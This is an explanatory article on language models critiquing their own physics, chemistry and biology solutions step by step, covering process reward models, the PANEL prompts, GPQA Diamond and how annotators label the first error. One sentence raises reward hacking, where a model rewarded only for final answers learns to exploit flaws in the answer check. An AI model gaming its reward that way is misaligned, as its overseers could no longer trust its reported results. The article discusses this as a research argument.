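# Step-by-step self-critique by language models as a check on physics, chemistry and biology solutions

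## Checking a solution one step at a time

Step-by-step self-critique is a method for catching mistakes in the written reasoning of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. After each step of a solution, the model receives an instruction to decide whether that step is right and, if not, to explain the mistake in a sentence or two. Researchers developed the method mainly to improve answers to hard problems in mathematics and science.

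Suppose a model gets the following problem. A car of mass 1,000 kg is travelling at 20 m/s when the driver brakes, and the brakes exert a constant force of 5,000 N. How far does the car go before it stops? The model writes:

1. By Newton's second law, the deceleration is 5,000 / 1,000 = 5 m/s².
2. The car loses 5 m/s of speed every second, so it stops after 20 / 5 = 4 s.
3. During those 4 s, its average speed is 20 m/s.
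4. The distance is the average speed times the time, 20 × 4 = 80 m.

Line 3 is wrong. The car slows evenly from 20 m/s to rest, so its average speed is 10 m/s and it travels 40 m.

Each numbered line is a *step*, a single move in a written solution, usually a sentence or a short paragraph long. The model that wrote the lines is the *solver*, and a model that assesses a step is a *judge*. The judge's decision, correct or incorrect, is the *verdict*, and its short explanation of what is wrong is the *critique*. For step 3, a good judge would return the verdict "incorrect" and a critique such as "The car slows evenly from 20 m/s to 0, so the average speed is 10 m/s." When the same model is both solver and judge, the result is a *self-critique*.

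It is less clear whether step 4 is also wrong. It follows from step 3 and its multiplication is right, but it gives a false distance. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 3,595 science and logic solutions with human labels, uses a common convention to avoid this problem. The judge has to report only the *first error*, meaning the earliest wrong step, or that there is none.

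### Right answers from wrong steps

The usual way to grade a model is to compare its final answer with a key. Researchers call this outcome-based checking, and call inspecting each step process-based checking. Comparing answers takes almost no effort, since a short program can do it, and it would catch the 80 m above. But it would miss mistakes that cancel out. Suppose the solver had followed the same false step 3 with a misremembered formula, in which distance is *half* the average speed times the time. It would get ½ × 20 × 4 = 40 m, which matches the key. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) gives an even smaller case. Asked to solve 2x + 4 = 10, a model takes half of 10 to get 5, subtracts 2 and reports x = 3, which is the right answer but isn't supported by anything in the working.

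In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind had people read solutions to grade-school word problems line by line. They measured the share of solutions with the right final answer that contained at least one wrong step, which they called the trace error rate. One model was trained with feedback only on its final answers, and another was trained to imitate solutions written by people. They got similar shares of final answers wrong, 23.5% and 22.3%, but their trace error rates were 19.8% and 11.4%. These rates are rough because the human raters often disagreed about what counts as a mistake. Counting only errors that both raters saw lowers the rates to 7.9% and 4.8%, while counting errors that either rater saw raises them to 31.7% and 18.0%.

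Models can now solve problems well beyond grade-school level, but the gap between their answers and their reasoning remains. For *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), PhD-level experts labelled about 300 solutions by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro without knowing which model wrote each one. They confirmed shortcuts in 26.5% of the physics solutions and 33.0% of the chemistry solutions. A shortcut need not contain a false statement, so these figures are not trace error rates. They do show that checking only the answer can still mislead, even with strong models.

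The answer key can also be wrong. Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions for measuring models, and is meant to be at the limit of expert knowledge. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 of its physics questions, which found 16 whose reference answer was incorrect or physically impossible. Outside benchmarks, there is often no key. When a chemist gives a model a problem nobody has solved yet, only the working can be checked.

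### Process reward models

People are too slow to read everything a model writes, so researchers train a *process reward model*, or PRM, to check the working instead. A PRM is usually a language model with extra training that scores each step of a solution, often with a number between 0 and 1 for the chance that the step is correct. An outcome reward model, by contrast, learns only from whether final answers were right. The word "reward" comes from reinforcement learning, in which training adjusts a model to produce output that receives higher numerical rewards. A PRM can supply those rewards, and it can also pick the best of several finished solutions.

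Uesato and colleagues trained an early process reward model (PRM). Annotators marked the first step with a major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, which gave 9,856 step labels. A model trained by imitation then wrote 96 solutions to every problem, and the PRM selected one. This lowered the trace error rate from 11.4% to 3.5%. An outcome reward model lowered it to 4.4%, so on easy arithmetic the step labels were only slightly more useful than final-answer labels, which take less work to collect.

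The case for step labels grew stronger when OpenAI collected far more of them. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people mark steps as positive, negative or neutral, with neutral for ambiguous cases such as a valid but subtly misleading step. For most of the data, labellers stopped at the first negative step. They produced about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a benchmark much harder than the grade-school one. The researchers then trained a version of GPT-4 to predict the label at the end of each step.

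To compare whole solutions, they needed one number for each, and they used the product of the step scores. If pᵢ is the PRM's probability that step i is correct, then a solution of n steps scores

p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ,

which they read as the probability that every step is correct. For the braking car, a PRM might give 0.98, 0.97, 0.20 and 0.90, and the solution would score 0.17. A rival solution with 0.95 on each of its four steps would score 0.81 and win. One bad step is enough to sink a solution, however good the rest of it looks.

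Lightman and colleagues used the PRM to choose from a large pool of solutions and solved 78.2% of 500 MATH problems kept out of training, more than they solved with an outcome reward model or by taking the most common answer. They tested science only as a side experiment, using recent American high-school exams. The PRM's choice was right on 48 of 60 chemistry questions, against 43 for the most common answer, and on 39 of 45 physics questions, against 37. A two-question lead in physics is weak evidence, and the researchers wrote that it was unknown how well their results would generalize beyond mathematics.

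Another argument for rewarding each step is safety. A model rewarded only for its answers may learn to exploit flaws in the answer check, while step rewards favour reasoning that people have reviewed and endorsed. Later work weakened the claim that step rewards also train better solvers. *Thinking Machines* (2025), a survey of reasoning methods, points out that DeepSeek-R1 reached superior performance with rewards for outcomes only. Even so, *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still counts process reward models (PRMs) as a central part of test-time scaling, which means using more computation while solving a problem. It also describes human step labels as expensive and hard to scale.

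### From a number to a sentence

*Dancing with Critiques* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposed replacing the PRM's numerical score with written critiques. In its method, PANEL, developed at Tencent and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, the solver writes several candidates for its next step, critiques each of them and then picks one. The researchers had three complaints about numerical scores.

Li and colleagues argue that a number loses information. A reader who sees a score of 0.20 on step 3 learns that the step is probably wrong, but learns nothing about the average speed. In their physics example, one candidate step rests on a false assumption and another misapplies Newton's second law. The two steps could get the same low score, although they need different repairs. This objection applies less to some newer PRMs. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes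 a family of "generative" PRMs that write a critique first and derive the score from it. Li and colleagues also concede that it is hard to measure how much more information a critique carries than a number.

Step labels are also scarce outside mathematics, and the evidence firmly supports PANEL on this point. As late as 2026, Sun and colleagues knew of only two publicly available PRMs trained on subjects beyond mathematics. A third had existed, but its makers lost the model when their rented servers shut down. All the earlier step-labelled datasets that Sun and colleagues reviewed for testing PRMs were mathematical. The labour involved in their own work suggests why. To label solutions in physics, chemistry and biology, they recruited people with a degree in the subject, trained them and tested their competency. Three annotators read every solution, taking about ten minutes each, and discussed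 their disagreements in up to two further rounds. The team discarded roughly 15% of the material, mostly because the annotators reached no majority or because the labels conflicted with the answer key.

Xiao and Zhu describe the standard way to label steps without people, which is to have a model finish the solution many times from a given step and count how often it reaches the known answer. This requires an answer key, and it measures whether a step is likely to lead to that answer rather than whether the step is true. For example, a solver that starts from the false step 3 above and makes the cancelling mistake still arrives at 40 m.

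The last complaint is that a separate *verifier*, the general name for anything that assesses solutions or steps, takes computation to train and effort to fit into a system. Self-critique avoids the training but takes computation of its own each time it is used. A PRM like the one Lightman and colleagues built can score every step in a single pass over the solution, whereas a judge that writes critiques has to generate new text at every step, and in PANEL for every candidate. Li and colleagues did not include a trained PRM among the methods they compared with PANEL, so their complaints are reasons to try written critiques instead of numerical scores, but a direct comparison is still missing.

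Self-critique is easy to adopt because the same model writes each step and judges it. It needs no labels or training, and moving from physics to biology takes only a different set of instructions. Xiao and Zhu list this among the advantages of verification in words, provided that the model already reasons well. A model that wrote down 20 m/s because it confuses initial speed with average speed may make the same mistake when it judges the step.

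### GPQA Diamond

PANEL's science results come from the GPQA Diamond benchmark. The full GPQA set has 448 four-option multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, each written by an expert. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people with or working towards a PhD in the relevant field got 65% of the full set right. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, after spending more than half an hour per question on average with free use of the web. Diamond is the hardest part, with 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong.

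Li and colleagues give each subject's score as a percentage but don't give the number of questions. That number can be worked out from the percentages, because each score has to match a whole number of right answers. The counts below fit the scores of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the smaller of their two models, when it worked without critique.

| Subject | Questions | Right answers | Score | Worth of one question |
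|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 86 | 24 | 27.9% | 1.2 points |
| Chemistry | 93 | 18 | 19.4% | 1.1 points |
| Biology | 19 | 9 | 47.4% | 5.3 points |
| All | 198 | 51 | 25.8% | 0.5 points |

With only 19 biology questions, a single lucky answer moves the biology score by more than five points, so differences in that score mean very little. The small Llama model answered 51 of all 198 questions correctly, barely more than the 49 or 50 expected from guessing. Models of that strength are now outdated. The benchmark-tracking website labindex lists the best models of June 2026 at 93–94% on Diamond, above the 81.3% it gives for experts.

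GPQA Diamond also lacks a key for checking individual steps; it has one only for the final answers. A higher score after self-critique means that the solver chose the right option more often, but it doesn't show whether the verdicts on the steps were correct. With four options, a solver with worthless reasoning would still choose the right one a quarter of the time. To test the verdicts, researchers need solutions in which people have marked the first error, as Sun and colleagues did.

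A judge can pass a wrong step as correct, which is a *miss*, and the car then stops 40 m too late. It can also reject a correct step, which is a *false alarm*, and the solver then tries to repair sound reasoning. Or it can rightly reject step 3 but wrongly attribute the error to the units. These mistakes raise the question of how far a model's verdicts on its own physics, chemistry and biology solutions can be trusted.

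## What it means for a single step to be correct

A step can be correct in one sense and wrong in another, so a verdict means little until it is clear which sense the judge applies. Consider a second short problem. A 2 kg trolley starts from rest and accelerates at 2.5 m/s² for 4 s. What is its kinetic energy, the energy it has because it is moving? A model writes:

1. The trolley starts from rest, so its speed is the acceleration times the time.
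2. That gives 2.5 × 4 = 12 m/s.
3. The kinetic energy is ½ × mass × speed² = ½ × 2 × 12² = 144 J.

Step 2 contains an error. The speed is 10 m/s, so the kinetic energy is ½ × 2 × 10² = 100 J. Step 3 applies the right formula and introduces no new error, but its result is false.

### Four standards

The most obvious standard is *truth*. Step 3 fails it because the trolley does not have 144 J of kinetic energy. A judge that checked only the arithmetic would pass the step, since ½ × 2 × 12² equals 144.

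Under *validity*, a step only has to follow from the problem and the steps before it. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025), a survey of such criteria, describes a strict version and a looser one. In the strict version, the earlier steps must entail the new step. In the looser version, the new step must not contradict them. Step 3 passes both, because if the speed were 12 m/s, the energy would be 144 J.

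*Reachability* concerns whether the solver can still get to the correct answer after the step. *MR-Ben* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that includes physics, chemistry and biology, divides steps into positive, neutral and negative ones. The solver can still reach the correct answer after a positive or neutral step, but a negative step leaves the path to it. Step 2 is negative, and a solver that continues faithfully from step 3 will not arrive at 100 J either.

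*Progress* means that the step brings the solution closer to the answer. Lightman and colleagues used the same three labels with different definitions. In their instructions, a step was "neutral" if it was appropriate, reasonable, correct and easy to verify, and "positive" if it also moved the solution forward. All other steps were "negative", including correct steps with too much calculation to check easily. Step 3 would finish the problem if it used 10 m/s, but it uses 12 m/s and so reaches the wrong answer.

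In PANEL's prompts, a correct step is mainly a valid one. For physics, Li and colleagues instruct the judge to mark a step correct if it is "physically and logically valid given the context", even if it is incomplete. The chemistry and biology prompts change only the word "physically". A step doesn't have to make progress to pass. The prompts also list misread laws and incorrect assumptions as errors, so a step that follows logically from a false law of physics should fail.

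The automatic labelling described by Xiao and Zhu measures reachability by counting successful completions. Reachability is also the standard with the clearest formal definition. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) points out that earlier work on step labels did not formally define correctness, and provides a definition. Under this definition, a step sₜ is correct if at least one correct solution contains it, meaning that some continuation sₜ₊₁, …, s_T ends in the right answer, and incorrect otherwise.

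This definition assumes that a solution with any incorrect step ends in a wrong answer. The assumption fails when mistakes cancel out or when the solver notices a mistake and corrects it. These exceptions are common. For *ProcessBench*, a benchmark of mathematical solutions from Alibaba's Qwen team, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts read solutions whose final answers were right. The experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of these solutions for grade-school problems and 51.8% for the hardest olympiad-level set. MR-Ben has a related difficulty. Its annotators look for the first step that makes the right answer unreachable, but they also do this for solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, which contain no such step.

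Another weakness of counting completions is that the result depends on which model writes them. A strong model may still reach the right answer after a mistake that would make a weaker one fail. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) therefore distinguishes a PRM, which assesses the current step, from a *value model*, which estimates the chance of success from that step on.

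### Errors inherited from earlier steps

The scores from a PRM and a value model differ most on step 3 of the trolley solution, which is valid but follows an earlier mistake. *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this pattern and gives such a step a value of 0 and a PRM score of 1. People who label steps by hand also disagree about how to label it.

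*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of olympiad-level proofs, marks a step incorrect if it relies on an earlier error, even when the step's own reasoning is sound. Many school examiners allow "error carried forward", giving credit for sound work on a wrong number, but the Hard2Verify guidelines forbid it because a competition proof earns full points only if all of it is correct. In their example, a solution claims that 1 + 1 = 3 and then adds 5 to get 8. Both steps count as incorrect, though 3 + 5 is 8.

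Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) name this case in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*. They link each step to its premises, the smallest set of earlier steps needed to verify it. A step with a fault of its own, such as step 2, is a *native error*, and a sound step with a faulty premise, such as step 3, is an *accumulation error*. A fourth step that worked out the trolley's weight from its mass would still be correct, because it doesn't use the speed, but a rule that marks every step after the first error as wrong would reject it.

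In two other sets of labelling rules, a step's label depends on what the solver does with an earlier mistake. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about sound recordings, passes a step that merely restates an earlier error but fails one that uses the error to advance. "So the trolley is moving at 12 m/s" would pass, and step 3 would fail. *Beyond the First Error* (2025), which proposes rules for labelling PRM training steps, also fails a step that builds on a mistake, but counts a step as correct if it corrects the mistake or starts a sound new approach.

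Zheng and colleagues considered the correctness of steps after an error too ambiguous to label. Their example is a solution that finds x = 2 when x should be 3 and then does flawless algebra with the 2. The task in ProcessBench is therefore only to give the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if there is none. For the trolley the answer is step 2, and step 3 does not have to be judged. Sun and colleagues adopted this rule for science. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) reaches the same result by labelling *prefixes*, meaning the solution from the start up to a given step. The prefix ending at step 1 is free of errors, but the prefixes ending at steps 2 and 3 both contain one, since every prefix that includes step 2 includes its error.

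The rule also saves labour. As Lightman and colleagues observed, deciding whether a solution is correct without an answer key already means looking for its first mistake, so marking where that mistake occurs adds almost no work.

Marking only the first error has two drawbacks. A judge that notices the wrong speed only at step 3 gets no credit, even though the warning would still help a user. The labels also don't record whether the model later corrects its error. This is the main objection in *Beyond the First Error*, because models that reason at length often return to earlier steps and fix them.

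PANEL's judge has no such rule, because it assesses the latest step each time the solver writes one. If it misses the slip in step 2, and "the context" means only the earlier steps, then step 3 is valid and should pass, as should every later step that uses 144 J correctly. One missed error could then make the whole solution wrong even though every later verdict follows the instructions. But the context also includes the problem, and a judge that recalculated the speed from it would reject step 3. The prompt allows both readings. Pandit and colleagues avoid this ambiguity in their own prompt by stating that a step resting on an earlier error is incorrect.

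### Omissions, irrelevant truths and approximations

The standards also disagree on some steps that don't inherit an error. Suppose someone throws a ball straight up from the ground at 20 m/s, and take gravity as 10 m/s². When is the ball 15 m high on its way down? The solver writes, "Setting 20t − 5t² = 15 gives t = 1 s." This is true, but the equation has a second solution, t = 3 s, when the ball is falling. The solver can still reach the right answer by going back for it, but a reader would take 1 s to be the only solution.

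If the solver had stopped at the equation, the step would be equally incomplete but harmless. Li and colleagues try to separate harmful omissions from harmless ones by telling the judge to excuse missing later steps unless the omission "leads to a misunderstanding or error". The judge has to predict whether it will, because the next line has not been written yet and might give 3 s. ProcessBench counts a missing condition or justification as an error if it affects the validity of the solution, and Hard2Verify counts a proof that skips a case as incorrect. Both sets of annotators have an easier task than PANEL's judge, since they can read on to see whether the solver returns to the missing case.

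A true but irrelevant step is more of a problem for the solver than for a judge of correctness. "The trolley weighs 2 × 9.8 = 19.6 N" is true and valid, and the solver can still reach the right answer from it, but it doesn't help find the kinetic energy. Lee and Hockenmaier treat irrelevance and redundancy as failures of usefulness, separate from validity. The step would pass under PANEL's wording, and Lightman and colleagues would label it neutral. Early in their data collection, they let solutions continue from neutral steps when no positive one was available. Some solutions then got stuck in long runs of reasonable remarks that made slow progress, and a judge of correctness alone would have had no reason to stop them.

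How much these borderline labels matter depends on how they are used. When Lightman and colleagues used their PRM to choose among finished solutions, counting neutral steps as bad instead of good lowered their score by only 0.8 percentage points. The idle steps in a finished solution have already been written, but in a search that picks one step at a time, as PANEL does, each idle step uses up a round of writing and judging.

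Steps that use approximations are harder to judge, because the same step can be right in one problem and wrong in another. The kinetic energy formula ½ × mass × speed² is an approximation. At 10 m/s its error is far too small to measure. For a particle at 80% of the speed of light, it gives 0.32mc², where m is the mass and c the speed of light. That is less than half the correct value from relativity, 0.67mc². Requiring exact truth would rule out nearly every calculation in physics, so judging a step means deciding how much error the problem allows.

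Li and colleagues list "incorrect assumptions or simplifications" among the errors to look for, and one of their sample chemistry critiques rejects ideal gas behaviour because the problem involves high pressure. They don't say how high the pressure must be, so the judge has to supply the threshold from its own knowledge of the subject. In multiple-choice questions, even a crude approximation can meet the reachability standard. If the options are 100 J and 200 J, a method that gives 104 J still leads to the right one.

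### Where one step ends

All these standards assume that the solution is already divided into steps, and where the divisions fall can change which steps count as correct. If the solver had written steps 2 and 3 of the trolley solution as one paragraph, that single step would contain the slip and be incorrect by any standard, so the problem of inherited error would not arise. If the solver had split step 3 into the formula, the substitution and the result, the formula would be correct by itself and only the substitution and the result would inherit the error.

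The simplest way to divide a solution into steps is to split it at every sentence or blank line. Lee and Hockenmaier note that a model's layout depends heavily on its training data, so this rule gives steps of uneven size. Zheng and colleagues found that some solvers put blank lines in the middle of unfinished thoughts, while others put several steps in one long paragraph. They removed all the line breaks and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct insert new ones at logical boundaries without changing the words. The model altered the content in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and they dropped any solution whose final answer changed. Sun and colleagues did the same with Qwen3-32B and checked 360 solutions by hand. Small changes to the wording should do little harm to the labels, because the annotators read the text after it has been re-divided.

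Even standardised ways of dividing solutions into steps give different step counts across benchmarks. In MR-Ben, where solvers numbered their own steps, solutions average 5.7 steps in physics, 5.6 in chemistry and 5.1 in biology. In the set that Sun and colleagues re-divided, the averages are 12.6, 13.4 and 13.7. Some of the difference may come from newer models writing longer solutions. More steps give a judge more chances to wrongly reject one. If a judge wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, and its mistakes are independent, it will accept 90% of correct five-step solutions but only 77% of correct thirteen-step ones.

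### How often human annotators agree

Annotators would always agree on where the first error is if the question were perfectly well defined and they never made mistakes. The table shows how often all three annotators that Sun and colleagues recruited agreed.

| Subject | Flawed solutions | Correct solutions | All solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 79.9% | 93.4% | 87.2% |
| Chemistry | 77.3% | 86.9% | 82.4% |
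| Biology | 69.6% | 82.2% | 76.2% |

Agreement is lower on flawed solutions partly because the annotators have to pick the same step out of a dozen or more. The figures overstate how often people agree independently, because they include changes of mind during the two rounds of discussion and exclude about 15% of the material, which the team discarded. If the discarded material was spread evenly across the subjects and none of it had unanimous labels, full agreement would drop to about 74% in physics, 70% in chemistry and 65% in biology.

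Agreement is no better in mathematics, which might seem the clearest case. Zheng and colleagues had three annotators judge each solution without conferring. When the three disagreed, they added a fourth and then a fifth until three gave the same answer. They discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three of the five agreed. Among the flawed solutions they kept, the first three annotators agreed on 66.7% for grade-school problems and 47.8% for the hardest set. The annotators had doctoral-level expertise and were given reference solutions.

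A vague definition causes only some of this disagreement. Some annotators also miss things, and others may not know the relevant fact. That lack of knowledge could explain the low agreement in biology, where the most common errors are false claims about the subject itself and the annotators needed only a bachelor's degree. The agreement rates don't show how much disagreement comes from the definition and how much from the annotators.

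Disagreement among annotators gives a rough limit for interpreting a judge's score. When two annotators outvoted a third, one of the three answers differed from the final label. On flawed solutions, these dissenting answers made up about 7% of the total in physics, 8% in chemistry and 10% in biology, even after discussion. A judge that located the first error in 95% of the flawed biology solutions would match the majority more often than the annotators did.

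## The prompts and the output they ask for

PANEL's judge gets its standard of correctness from a *prompt*, the instructions that a language model receives before it writes. Li and colleagues wrote separate prompts for physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics. The physics prompt is just under 300 words long and gives the judge a role, a standard of correctness, a list of errors to look for and a format for the reply. Li and colleagues compared PANEL with a version that had no critiques, but they did not test removing or rewording individual parts of a prompt, so we can only infer the purpose of each part from its wording.

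### The physics prompt

Li and colleagues first tell the judge that it is an expert physicist, and they name seven fields: classical mechanics, electromagnetism, quantum mechanics, thermodynamics, relativistic mechanics, astrophysics and optics. This role probably brings out the vocabulary and habits of physics writing that the model picked up in training, but it can't supply physics that the model doesn't know. The list is broad enough for one prompt to serve almost any physics question, and the words "including but not limited to" cover the rest.

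The judge's task is to check only "the latest reasoning step". This suits PANEL because the solver writes five candidates for the next step, all continuing from the same earlier steps, and then picks one. Criticism of an earlier step would apply equally to all five and would not help the solver choose. The drawback is that PANEL never goes back to check a step again after the solver has picked it.

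The prompt then defines the judge's goal as finding "logical, mathematical, or conceptual errors" that are "specific to physics". Taken literally, this would exclude the error 2.5 × 4 = 12 in the trolley problem, because multiplication errors aren't specific to physics. However, the list of common errors further down begins with incorrect calculations, which makes clear that such errors count.

The rule against penalising a step for being incomplete comes before that list. Almost every step of an unfinished solution is incomplete, so without the rule a judge might reject a sound first step because it doesn't reach the answer.

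The list has three classes of error. Mathematical errors include wrong calculations, algebra and unit conversions, as well as misapplied formulas. Conceptual errors include misinterpreted physical laws and incorrect assumptions or simplifications. Logical errors include contradictions, unjustified jumps and misreadings of the problem or of earlier steps. The list can work as a checklist, because a judge prompted with "unit conversions" is more likely to check the units. But it may also push the judge towards finding a fault in a sound step, because the prompt describes many possible faults and only one thing to excuse.

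The prompt then gives three sample critiques. The first is "The calculation of the force is incorrect because Newton's second law was misapplied." The second cites a violation of energy conservation, and the third cites an assumption of constant velocity that the problem rules out, which is close to the right critique for the braking car. Each names a fault in a single sentence, which shows the judge how long and how direct a critique should be. The samples are less helpful as models of content, because the first doesn't explain how the solver misapplied the law and none of them gives a corrected value. All three also describe wrong steps, so the judge never sees an example of a step it should accept.

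The last part of the prompt defines a reply with two fields. The "correctness" field holds either "correct" or "incorrect", and the "critique" field explains the error in an incorrect step or stays empty for a correct one. Li and colleagues ask for the location of the core mistake and the reason it is wrong, in as few words as possible, with bullet points if there are several mistakes. The field names and quotation marks resemble JSON, a common format for passing data between programs, although the prompt doesn't name it. Fixed field names let a program extract the verdict without interpreting a paragraph. Short critiques also reduce the text in the next stage, where the solver reads five candidates and their critiques before each choice. The reply has no place for "cannot tell", a degree of confidence or a corrected version of the step.

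### The chemistry, biology and mathematics prompts

The other prompts follow the same plan. The table shows where their parts differ.

| | Physics | Chemistry | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fields named in the role | 7 | 4 | None | None |
| Errors named in the goal | Logical, mathematical, conceptual | Logical, mathematical, conceptual | Logical, factual, conceptual | Logical, mathematical, contextual |
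| Classes in the error list | Mathematical, conceptual, logical | Mathematical, conceptual, logical | Factual, conceptual, logical, mathematical | Four entries without classes |
| Sample critiques | 3 | 2 | 2 | None |
| Output instructions | Yes | Yes | Missing as printed | Yes |

The chemistry prompt differs from the physics prompt mainly in its examples. In the mathematical class, stoichiometric ratios, the proportions in which substances react, replace algebra. The conceptual class includes reaction mechanisms, periodic trends and Le Chatelier's principle, by which a system in equilibrium shifts to counteract a change. The chemistry prompt also gives two examples of a bad simplification, ignoring side reactions and assuming ideal behaviour. The list in the physics prompt has no such examples, although physics problems often rely on simplifications.

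The biology prompt differs more. Its list begins with factual errors, a class that the physics and chemistry prompts don't have. These errors include misidentifying a biological molecule, misreading experimental data, and confusing mitosis (the division that produces ordinary body cells) with meiosis (which produces eggs and sperm). Putting factual errors first suits biology, where false claims are the main kind of error.

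The goal in the biology prompt covers logical, factual and conceptual errors, but this list adds a fourth class for wrong calculations and statistics, with population genetics and enzyme kinetics as examples. Suppose a solver works out what fraction of people carry two copies of a gene variant with a frequency of 0.1, and writes 0.1² = 0.02 instead of 0.01. A judge that kept strictly to the goal might pass this step, even though it counts as an error under the list. The mismatch may make little difference in practice, because the judge reads both passages.

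A more serious problem is that the biology prompt, as printed in the paper, stops after its sample critiques. It leaves out the names of the two fields and the instruction to give a correct step an empty critique. A judge that received only this text might write a paragraph of praise for a correct step, and a program looking for the word "correctness" would find nothing. The ending may have been lost from the figure, since the other three prompts finish with nearly identical instructions. The code that Li and colleagues released with the paper may contain the full version, but anyone who copies the prompt from the paper has to add the ending. GPQA Diamond has too few biology questions to tell from PANEL's scores whether the biology judge worked without it.

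The mathematics prompt is the shortest. It lists four kinds of error and has no sample critiques, so the judge has to infer the style of a critique from the output instructions.

### A worked example

The printed prompts contain only instructions. They don't show how the problem, earlier steps and latest step appear in the judge's input, so the layout below is a guess. The problem, steps and reply are invented and don't come from PANEL's experiments.

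| Part of the input | Text |
|---|---|
| Problem | A rope drags a 5 kg block along a level floor. It pulls with 20 N at 30° above the horizontal. The coefficient of friction is 0.2. What is the block's acceleration? Take g = 9.8 m/s². |
| Earlier steps | 1. The block's weight is 5 × 9.8 = 49 N. 2. The horizontal part of the pull is 20 × cos 30° = 17.3 N. |
| Latest step | 3. The block doesn't move up or down, so the normal force equals its weight, 49 N. |

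The normal force is the force with which the floor pushes up on the block. Step 3 is right that the vertical forces must balance, but it leaves one of them out. The rope pulls partly upwards, with a force of 20 × sin 30° = 10 N, so the floor has to supply only 49 − 10 = 39 N. A good reply would be:

```
{
  "correctness": "incorrect",
  "critique": "The normal force does not equal the weight, because the rope also pulls up with 20 × sin 30° = 10 N. It is 49 − 10 = 39 N."
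}
```

The error changes the acceleration because friction depends on the normal force. With a normal force of 49 N, the friction is 0.2 × 49 = 9.8 N and the acceleration is (17.3 − 9.8) / 5 = 1.5 m/s². With 39 N, the friction is 7.8 N and the acceleration is 1.9 m/s².

This critique gives the location and the reason, as the prompt requires, and also the correct value, which isn't required. A judge that copied the first sample critique could write that the calculation of the force is incorrect because the solver misapplied Newton's second law. That would be just as short and also true, but it doesn't mention the rope, so a reader who had overlooked the upward pull would still not know what to change. The prompt gives the judge no reason to prefer the more useful version.

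The reply also doesn't include the error's class. The error in step 3 could be conceptual, because the step assumes that a normal force always equals the weight, or logical, because the step ignores a force given in the problem. A critique can be good without this classification, but a researcher who wanted to count conceptual errors would have to classify the critiques afterwards.

### Empty critiques and early verdicts

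Li and colleagues describe their critiques as explaining both the strengths and the weaknesses of each step. Their prompts ask only for weaknesses. Suppose the solver had written these two candidates for step 3:

- The normal force is 49 − 20 × sin 30° = 39 N.
- The block's mass is 5 kg, which is 5,000 g.

The first candidate is a necessary part of the solution, while the second is true but useless. A judge that follows the prompt marks both as correct and leaves both critiques empty, so its two replies are identical.

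In the method's formal description, the critique of a candidate step c is Q(c | s), where s is the solution so far. The formula doesn't include the other candidates, so the judge assesses each one separately and can't compare them. The solver compares them afterwards, when it chooses one with a probability that depends on s, all the candidates and all the critiques. If every critique is empty, the solver's own model has found no error in any candidate, and the solver has to choose by the content of the steps, much as it would without critiques.

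This weakens the argument that a number loses information that a critique would keep. The argument holds for wrong steps, but for two correct steps a PRM can at least return different scores, such as 0.97 and 0.88, whereas PANEL's judge returns the same reply twice. The more useful step wouldn't necessarily get the higher score, since most PRMs learn to assess correctness, not progress. Still, the better a solver is, the more often all five of its candidates will be correct, and the less often the critiques will contain anything.

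The order of the fields may also matter. A language model writes its output in small pieces called tokens. Each token depends on the text before it, and the model can't go back to change earlier ones. If the verdict comes first, the model has to choose "correct" or "incorrect" before it has written any analysis. In the block problem, it would choose before writing the decisive calculation, 20 × sin 30° = 10 N, which appears only in the critique.

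If the judge starts with "correct" for a flawed solution, the critique must stay empty. The judge then never writes down the calculation that would have exposed the error, and a reader has nothing to check. If the judge starts with "incorrect" for the sound candidate with 39 N, it has to invent a fault. It might write that the normal force must equal the weight. This looks like a real critique, and the solver may accept it.

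Reversing the two fields would not fix this on its own, because a judge that leaves the critique empty has already accepted the step. The judge would also need to write an analysis of the steps it accepts. Models that think before they reply avoid the problem, since they can work out the upward pull before they fill in the first field. A model without a separate thinking phase could do the same by writing a short analysis above the two fields, which the prompt neither requests nor forbids.

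### Three other output formats

Sun and colleagues ask a judge for a single number, the position of the first error. *ProJudge* (Ai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) asks for a verdict, an error type and an explanation for every step. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) trains a judge to write a *rationale*, a short analysis, before each verdict. All three judges read a finished solution, unlike PANEL's, which reads an unfinished one.

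Suppose the solver carries its mistake through to the end of the block problem, getting a friction of 9.8 N in step 4 and an acceleration of 1.5 m/s² in step 5. The replies in the table are again invented.

| Reply format | Used by | Reply for the block solution |
|---|---|---|
| One step number | Sun and colleagues | 3 |
| Verdict, error type and explanation for every step | Ai and colleagues | For step 3: 0, "Reasoning Error", "Ignores the upward pull of the rope." For steps 1 and 2: 1 and two empty fields. Steps 4 and 5 need entries too. |
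| Rationale and then verdict for every step | Rahman and colleagues | For step 3: "The rope pulls up with 10 N, so the floor supplies only 39 N. This step is incorrect." Every other step gets a similar entry, and the reply ends with "No" for the whole solution. |

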